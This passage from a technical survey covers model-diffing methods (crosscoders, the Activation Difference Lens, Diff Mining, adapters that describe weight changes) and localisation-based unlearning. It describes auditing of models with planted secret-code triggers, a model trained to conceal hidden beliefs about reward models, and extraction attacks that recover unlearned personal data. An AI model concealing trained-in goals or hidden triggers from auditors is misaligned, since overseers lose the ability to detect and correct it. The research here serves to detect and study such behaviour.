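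$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The original version minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

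Since both models share $f_j$, the lengths of the two directions should show how much each model needs the latent. If the base model has no use for it, training should shrink $d_j^{\text{base}}$ to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put this comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

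They call a latent "chat-only" above 0.9, "base-only" below 0.1 and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6. Minder and colleagues found that most of the chat-only latents in an L1 crosscoder do not represent concepts that chat training added, even though the latents form three clear groups on this scale.

### How a shared concept can look new

The L1 penalty causes two kinds of error. In *complete shrinkage*, a concept exists in both models but is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes the weaker version. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If $f_j$ is 1, training sets the length $b$ of the base direction to minimise $(0.1 - b)^2 + \lambda b$. This gives $b = 0.1 - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the base direction disappears, while the chat direction only shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The latent then has a $\Delta_j$ of 1,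 although the base model also has the concept.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents, one for each model. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda f_j(1 + 1)$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent incur $\lambda f_j$ each, for the same total, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues devised *Latent Scaling*. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits some target vectors $y_i$ over many texts:

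$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, y_i^\top d_j^{\text{chat}}}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

Minder and colleagues divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. When the targets are the reconstruction errors, a high ratio indicates shrinkage, because the missing concept is still in the base model's error. When the targets are the reconstructions, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

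They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \cdot k$ strongest latent activations in a batch of $n$ texts and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction, and splitting a concept in two takes a second place among the active latents. Most of the chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test, and $\Delta_j$ agreed well with the two ratios (correlations of 0.87 and 0.73). They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

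The surviving latents were also easier to interpret. One was active on requests for dangerous instructions, another on false statements by the user, and another on questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers.

### Do the new latents change what the model does?

As a causal test, Minder and colleagues also added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. This is zero if both assign the same probabilities to every next token.

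Using the whole crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ into two halves. The more chat-specific half reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, $\Delta_j$ did not pick out the important latents. BatchTopK therefore finds differences that affect the chat model's output, at least as a group.

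The test also shows how much the crosscoder leaves out. Over full answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The percentages don't measure changes in the second half of the network, because even the starting point used the chat model's later layers.

Those later layers may depend on the earlier ones having changed too. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing them with activations from both the fine-tuned model and the original. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on maths, the late layers depended little on the earlier changes. Even with the original model's activations as input, they moved the margin for the target answer by more than three logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). In another model, a change in the late layers might have no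 effect without the changes in earlier layers.

A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that has become active in new situations. The latent for false statements by the user, for example, might be either.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders favour shared latents, because one shared latent lowers the reconstruction error for two models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

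A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Barez and colleagues list this among the standard methods for models with the same architecture. All of the autoencoder's latents then describe what changed. On the two Gemma models, a difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions over full answers, against about 60% for the crosscoder. One with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. However, subtraction removes whatever the models have in common, so a latent for refusal could reflect either a new concept or a stronger version of an old one.

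*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts from an autoencoder trained on the original model and fine-tunes that autoencoder too. According to Barez and colleagues, the autoencoder is trained first on the original model's activations on the new training data, then on the fine-tuned model's activations on the old data, and finally on the fine-tuned model's activations on the new data. This helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of changed weights. A latent that changes in the first step, when only the text is new, is poor evidence that fine-tuning changed the model.

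### Reading narrow fine-tuning from unrelated text

If the fine-tuning data covers only one subject, an average may be enough to reveal it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 random web texts, take the middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, and average the difference:

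$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right],$$

where $j$ is now the position and "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. They convert $\bar\delta_j$ into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word and records what the model predicts. They also add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests.

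One test model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, the vector produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To measure how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it guess what the fine-tuning was for. A second model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included 20 trained on false facts and six with emergent misalignment.

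| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is modest. For a false-fact model, it means the agent identified the subject, such as cake baking, but none of the false claims.

The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by keeping the idea of cake active constantly. The researchers tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ to the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, but not Gemma, where resetting almost any direction did some harm. The direction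 therefore affects how these models process text, but the test does not show that a model needs it to state the false facts.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for ordinary crosscoders because the change is small and rarely active, so ignoring it hardly increases the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

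$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of latents set aside for what the models do not share. The remaining 20% may be active more often, but they cannot help predict the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then run both models on all the answers.

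Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A test counted as a success if at least one of the top three latents both changed the behaviour when used for steering and was active on relevant texts. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with a reserved set of shared latents on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

For the false facts about baking, adding the latent's direction made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Subtracting the direction from the original model gave the usual answers, which proves little because that model never made the false claim. The emergent misalignment experiment gives better evidence. Adding one latent's direction increased misaligned answers in both the original and fine-tuned models, and subtracting it reduced them in the fine-tuned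 model, though this effect was weaker. Because adding the direction also affects the original model, fine-tuning may have made an existing tendency more active instead of creating it.

The weakest result was for the model that had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts. In the original model, it mostly increased talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. But subtracting the latent stopped the fine-tuned model from naming cats when asked directly for its favourite animal.

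Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. On a scale like $\Delta_j$, all non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the two models had no differences to find. Comparing two models that differ in many harmless ways would be a harder test.

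In one comparison, a grader could infer the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well with Delta-Crosscoder as with the Activation Difference Lens for misalignment and false facts, but less well for the preference for cats. Delta-Crosscoder also needs a training run on about 200 million tokens, while the lens needs only an average over short texts. But Delta-Crosscoder provides separate latents that a researcher can add or subtract one at a time.

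### Are these test models too easy to read?

Minder, Slocum and colleagues warn that their method's success may not carry over to real post-training, which covers many subjects. When they tried it on broadly chat-tuned models, it found little or nothing. They also compared a base model with a chat model that had later learned false facts. They could still detect the false facts, so the narrow training had left a stronger signal than the much broader chat training.

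Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents already made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2. Some of this was because the fine-tuning data was learned less well. In the Llama model, the traces fell to the baseline, but belief in the false facts also weakened. That belief weakened less in the other two models.

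*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on these harder cases by comparing output scores (logits) instead of activations. For each position in a set of web texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most after fine-tuning, then picks out the tokens that appear on the most lists. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two web documents per fine-tuning document.

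They also applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. Reward models score answers during training. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models like recipes to include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. When the input was Spanish or multilingual text, names of colours appeared, matching a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs, and they counted vague matches such as "Tech" and "math". An auditor without the list would get some useful subjects to ask about, but would still have to discover what the model believes about them.

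This is still a planted behaviour, and Diff Mining does not intervene in the model, so it shows a change but not its cause. Its results can still contain traces of the training data. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and programming, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) also compares the output probabilities of the two models, but uses them to generate text. This text reproduces planted facts where the Activation Difference Lens gives only a general subject. In one case it included a fictional person whom nobody had meant to plant. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing this character, and the fine-tuned model had learned it. This is unusually direct evidence of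 where the data came from, but it depends on the model having memorised a distinctive detail.

### Training an adapter to describe the change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to report its own changes in words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a different known change, such as a fondness for basketball.
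2. Train a single LoRA adapter that works with every copy. When the adapter is attached to copy $M_i$ and the prompt asks what topic it was trained on, the model should give the correct answer $y_i$.
3. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same question.

In the first experiment, each copy brought up its favourite topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, a judge rated the answers given with the adapter 4.76 out of 5 on average for similarity to the true topic. Answers from copies asked directly without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on the copies' answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character in the prompt, a kind of trigger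 that was not in its training data.

In the second experiment, each copy had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce a headline that none of the stories contained. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

The adapters did not transfer between the two tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the one trained on topics scored 1.25 on news, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on topics, barely better than no adapter. Adapters trained to name the secret code instead of the topic got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. Naming the topic may only require the model to set off the hidden behaviour, whereas naming the code requires it to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises the code.

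The adapter's answer is a prediction about what changed, and its accuracy on planted cases is the only reason to trust it. An adapter that has learned only to name topics would presumably name one even for a model that has none. Goel and colleagues do not know whether the adapter reads the changed weights or the activations that result from them. They did not remove anything to test whether it was a cause, and the adapter's answers describe the training data in general terms without identifying individual documents.

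### Comparing models with different architectures

All these methods need an earlier version of the same model, or at least a closely related one. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (March 2026) presents a tool for comparing models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give the details in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its latents before training into a shared group and one group for each model. A latent in model A's group has no direction in model B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one. Because the two models may tokenize text differently, the researchers first align the corresponding stretches. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when it had too few latents for all of them.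 It usually raised more false alarms too, which the researchers accept because an auditor can discard a false alarm but cannot investigate a feature the tool missed.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most of the latents marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers searched the automatic descriptions for potentially worrying ones and tested those by steering:

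- **Chinese Communist Party alignment** (Qwen). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. With this latent suppressed it answered more truthfully, and with it amplified it wrote propaganda.
- **American exceptionalism** (Llama). Amplifying the latent produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.
- **Copyright refusal** (GPT-OSS). With the latent suppressed, the model tried to supply song lyrics, mostly inaccurately. With it amplified, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

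The first and third latents therefore have causal support in both directions. For American exceptionalism, the evidence shows only that the direction can produce such claims, not that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. Earlier research had led the team to look for political differences, but they did not expect the copyright latent, so it is better evidence that the tool can find something nobody was looking for. Across five training runs, the party-alignment latent appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism latent in four, and narrower latents about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three.

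"Exclusive" refers to how a model represents something. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but Jiralerspong and Bricken found no matching direction in its activations. To check this without the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer the steering directions, which had almost no effect in the other model. A better map might still find a counterpart, and they treat the score as a proxy. Their tool also had trouble in early tests comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, the only kind of comparison in which earlier studies had shown crosscoders to be useful.

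Anthropic states that the tool does not determine where a feature came from. The developers may have trained for it deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its data. A similar party-alignment latent in the DeepSeek model doesn't show which happened, because that model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B and may have inherited the behaviour. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing training pipelines, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini, or retraining on altered data. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has not published the data needed for either.

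## Where is a fact stored, and does knowing the place help to remove it?

Comparing a model with an earlier version can show what fine-tuning changed, but most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and the only version before that is a random network. To remove a fact learned in pretraining, researchers might instead look for the weights that store it and change only those. Several editing and unlearning methods work this way. They assume that a fact is stored in a particular place that researchers can find, and that changing the weights there works better than changing weights elsewhere.

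### Causal tracing

The best-known way to look for the place is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The model processes it three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation.
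2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about which building the prompt describes, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token $i$ and one layer $\ell$, and lets the model finish.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

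$$\text{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information passes through the network.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject (such as "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP module's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations near the end of the network, just before the answer, also had strong effects, which is expected because the answer has to be there by then.

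Meng and colleagues also froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those activations seem to work through the MLPs above them. The researchers concluded from this that middle MLP layers recognise the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They then built an editing method, ROME, that rewrites part of a single MLP layer, and used it to give models new answers, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle. The edits succeeded, which seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the facts were stored.

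### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps predict where an edit will succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range of 4 to 9 that editing methods usually change, but edits within that range still worked on them. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

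These percentages are a little less striking than they look. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding held when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three more editing methods and four more tasks, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less probable. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

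Both results can be true because tracing shows where activations carry a fact when the model runs normally, whereas editing shows where a change can override it. The residual stream is a sum, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what other layers add. If layers 16 to 20 together push the output three units towards "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds five units towards "Paris" outweighs them, even though layer 6 never stored the fact. Hase and colleagues offer this hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact.

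An override is enough to change an answer but not to remove a fact, because layers 16 to 20 in the example still push towards "Seattle". Hase and colleagues scored even their erasure task by the model's output probabilities, so their results don't show whether choosing a better place to edit would make a removal last.

### Fact lookup and random weights

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, suspected that causal tracing finds the wrong components for removing facts. Because it measures effects on the output, it tends to select components that extract and format the answer, while the knowledge itself enters earlier. They instead tried to find the layers where the model looks up the fact. They trained probes to predict the sport of each of 1,567 athletes from the activations after every layer, then selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply.

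They then fine-tuned only these layers so that 16 or 64 athletes would play a different sport. For comparison, they trained an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model. Averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the results differed most on tests that did not use the original prompt. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup layers produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the traced components recovered up to 63% of the lost answers, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers.

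Probes supported the same conclusion, since they could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited at the traced components. This is the weakest of the three tests, though, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers. The relearning result comes from a single task, because on the others relearning was either too easy or too hard regardless of where the edit was. The choice of components made little difference when they changed every athlete in a sport at once. Most of their experiments also replaced a fact with a false one, which is not quite the same as removing it.

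*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides more evidence for precise targeting. Hong, Yu and colleagues found that common unlearning methods barely alter the weight vectors that encode a concept, whereas directly deleting those vectors removes the knowledge.

The best evidence against it comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They worked with the "value vectors" of MLP modules. An MLP's output is

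$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where the coefficients $m_i(x)$ depend on the input and the value vectors $v_i$ are fixed weights, which many researchers regard as the place where facts sit. Three existing localisation methods each selected the 10% of value vectors most relevant to a set of TOFU's fictitious authors. Unlearning that changed only the selected vectors gave a worse balance between forgetting and retention than unlearning that changed a random 10%. In Llama 3.1 8B the margin over the best of the three was tiny (0.529 against 0.525, on a scale where higher is better), but in OLMo 2 7B it was larger (0.582 against 0.542).

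Perhaps the three methods had simply picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, which gave them the retain-only model.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by updating only those.
3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

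The right vectors gave no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, the lowest p-value was 0.31. Each comparison used only five random seeds and could have missed a small benefit, but the averages were also close. In one typical case, the right vectors scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625. Lee and colleagues then trained the model to reproduce the retain-only model's MLP outputs directly, layer by layer, and this worked about as well with the wrong vectors as with the right ones.

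So the weights that learned a fact are not the only ones that can cancel it. This is the same kind of override as in editing, with the same limitation. Both measures depend on the model's outputs. One is TOFU's comparison with the retain-only model, and the other is how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Neither shows whether a fact is gone or is cancelled out by a change elsewhere. The experiment also covered only MLPs, and ordinary training does not confine a fact to a tenth of the value vectors.

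### Planting personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) test whether removed knowledge comes back when its storage location is known. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal details of 1,200 people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually from across the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With shares of 1% or 2%, the models memorised too little.

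Three of the groups form the forget set and three the retain set. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues measure localisation precision with an AUROC. The simplest version compares how much the forget groups' weights changed with how much the other weights did, and 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately. They also try other scores, such as whether a change reversed what the model had learned, and use the best one for each method.

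For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method did much better than chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It treats the answers to be forgotten as the rejected half of a preference pair. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are supposed to locate knowledge before changing it, did slightly worse, and restricting the measurement to the components they can edit did not improve their scores. A comparison method called OracleGrad scored 0.915, but this means little by itself because the researchers specified which weights it should change.

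Judged by the model's answers, SimNPO removed the email addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, much as Lee and colleagues would have predicted. To test whether the knowledge would return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other people, then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details of 100 people. The OracleGrad model leaked the fewest email addresses and the SimNPO model somewhat more, while the AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked a large share. Changing the right weights may therefore matter little for removing an answer initially, but more for preventing its return.

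The evidence for this is still mixed. On phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and in one setting the imprecise MemFlex leaked nothing. OracleGrad also trains with a different loss from the other methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of location less cleanly than Lee and colleagues' random control did. Boglioni and colleagues accept that a fact may not have a compact location in an ordinary model.

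Even a correct location can go out of date, because unlearning is a form of training and training changes the network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against locating components once and relying on the result throughout training. In its experiments, gradient-based localisation methods were better at identifying some of the components that would matter later.

### Forming an answer and reading it out

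Causal tracing also leaves unclear what the restored activation contains. Suppose putting back the activation at "Needle" makes the model answer "Seattle" again. The activation may already carry "Seattle", or it may carry only "this is the Space Needle" and the layers above it may then look up the city. Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLPs suggests that this later lookup does happen when the restored activation is in the lowest layers. A successful restoration therefore can't show at which point the answer was ready.

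Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, resolved this by patching into a model that never learned the fact. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU's fictitious authors (the full model) and another on all but ten of them (the retain-only model). Both models received a question about one of the ten, together with the part of the answer written so far. The researchers then copied one activation, at the last token and a chosen layer, from the full model into the retain-only model and let the retain-only model finish the answer. Its remaining layers were never trained on that author, so if it produces the right token, that token must have come from the copied activation.

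Without help, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. It could do this without knowing the authors because much of an answer follows from the question and from ordinary grammar. With the copied activation it predicted all of them. That figure would be unremarkable if the copy only worked at the last layer, where an activation is almost the answer itself. What matters is how early the copying begins to work. For an input $x$ whose correct next token is $t$, Kim and colleagues define the boundary as

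$$\ell^\star(x) = \min\left\{\ell : \tilde M_{k+1:L}\big(h_k(x)\big) \text{ gives } t \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\right\},$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the full model's activation at layer $k$ and $\tilde M_{k+1:L}$ stands for the retain-only model's remaining layers. Up to the boundary, the model forms the answer. After it, the remaining layers only read the answer out, which a model that has never seen the fact can do equally well. An unlearning method should therefore disrupt the formation and leave the readout alone.

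The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retain-only model could not predict by itself. An average over many facts, like the one that pointed to layer 15 in GPT-2 XL, hides this variation. An unlearning method that always uses the same layer will intervene too early for some answers, so later layers can still form them. For others it will intervene too late and damage the readout.

In practice nobody has the retain-only model, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the correct token stays in first place. It then trains the model to make the activation at that layer perpendicular to the token's output vector $w_t$, by minimising

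$$\left(\frac{\langle \phi(h),\, w_t\rangle}{\lVert \phi(h)\rVert\, \lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's final rescaling step. The gradient of this loss reaches only the layers up to the boundary. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values.

When the task was to forget ten authors, TULIP reached an average p-value of 0.89 in TOFU's comparison with the retain-only model, while the best of five other methods reached 0.54. TULIP also kept more of the model's other knowledge than that method did. When the researchers asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, the models produced by several other methods still gave "Hina Ameen", the name to be forgotten. TULIP's model gave "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong answer as the retain-only model.

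Kim and colleagues also applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for all inputs, and then at a fixed distance before or after each input's estimated boundary. Both variants did worse than TULIP itself, although they ran these comparisons only once. When they moved four other methods to the layers that TULIP selects, all four produced more forgetting. Knowing the place does help here, but the place is a stage in processing one particular input. Lee and colleagues tested a different kind of place, a set of weights that stores the fact.

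TULIP's result held up when the researchers rephrased the questions (0.81). When they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, it fell to 0.30, below the best rival's 0.45. The researchers suspect that a change along a single direction is too narrow to survive such coarse rounding. The loss targets exactly what the logit lens reads, so traces of the answer in other directions could remain. Neither test retrains the model, so they don't show how TULIP would fare against retraining, the kind of attack that separated the methods in LACUNA.

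### Entanglement and collateral damage

Removing a fact in the right place may still damage other knowledge if the model uses the same internal structure for both. Researchers call this overlap entanglement and had long assumed that it makes unlearning harder. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, which left other explanations open. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead.

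They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Under the training regime they tested, biology articles could change only the reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with those weights switched off. The regime covered a different share of the training steps in each model, from none to all. The longer it lasted, the further apart the final activations for biology and for other subjects were, by three different measures.

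The researchers then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, without giving them any information about the reserved weights. They compared the damage to other knowledge at an equal level of forgetting, which they set at a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology articles:

| Unlearning method | Damage to other knowledge in the least entangled models, relative to the most entangled |
|---|---|
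| Raise the loss on biology text | About 4 times lower |
| Steer activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
| Push the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times lower |

The last difference is small enough that the error ranges overlap. Steering activations did very little damage in any of the models, so a fourfold reduction there matters little in practice. The effect also did not grow smoothly. The models fell into two groups, one in which the regime covered at most 40% of training and one in which it covered at least 60%. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, were damaged more than distant ones. For two of the three methods, the damage to these close subjects was also smaller in the less entangled models.

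Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training regime may have changed more than entanglement. It may also have changed where knowledge is stored, because it concentrates biology in a small set of weights. The experiment shows that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage when the data and the unlearning method stay the same, but it can't fully separate the effect of how much knowledge overlaps from the effect of how widely it is spread.

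### Predicting which facts resist removal

Within one model, some facts are also much harder to unlearn than others. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, try to predict this from circuits, where a circuit is the set of connections between components that matter for a particular prediction. They first run an unlearning procedure to find examples that the model forgets easily and examples that it retains, and extract a reference circuit for each kind. The difficulty of a new example then depends on the similarity of its circuit to the easy reference ($s_E$) and to the hard one ($s_H$):

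$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

An example with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$, which is fairly easy.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to build easier and harder forget sets from TOFU. Averaged over four unlearning methods, unlearning effectiveness was 57.8 out of 100 on the standard forget set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also did more damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02). Easy examples relied more on connections between MLPs in the early and middle layers, while hard examples relied more on late connections, some of which lead straight to the output.

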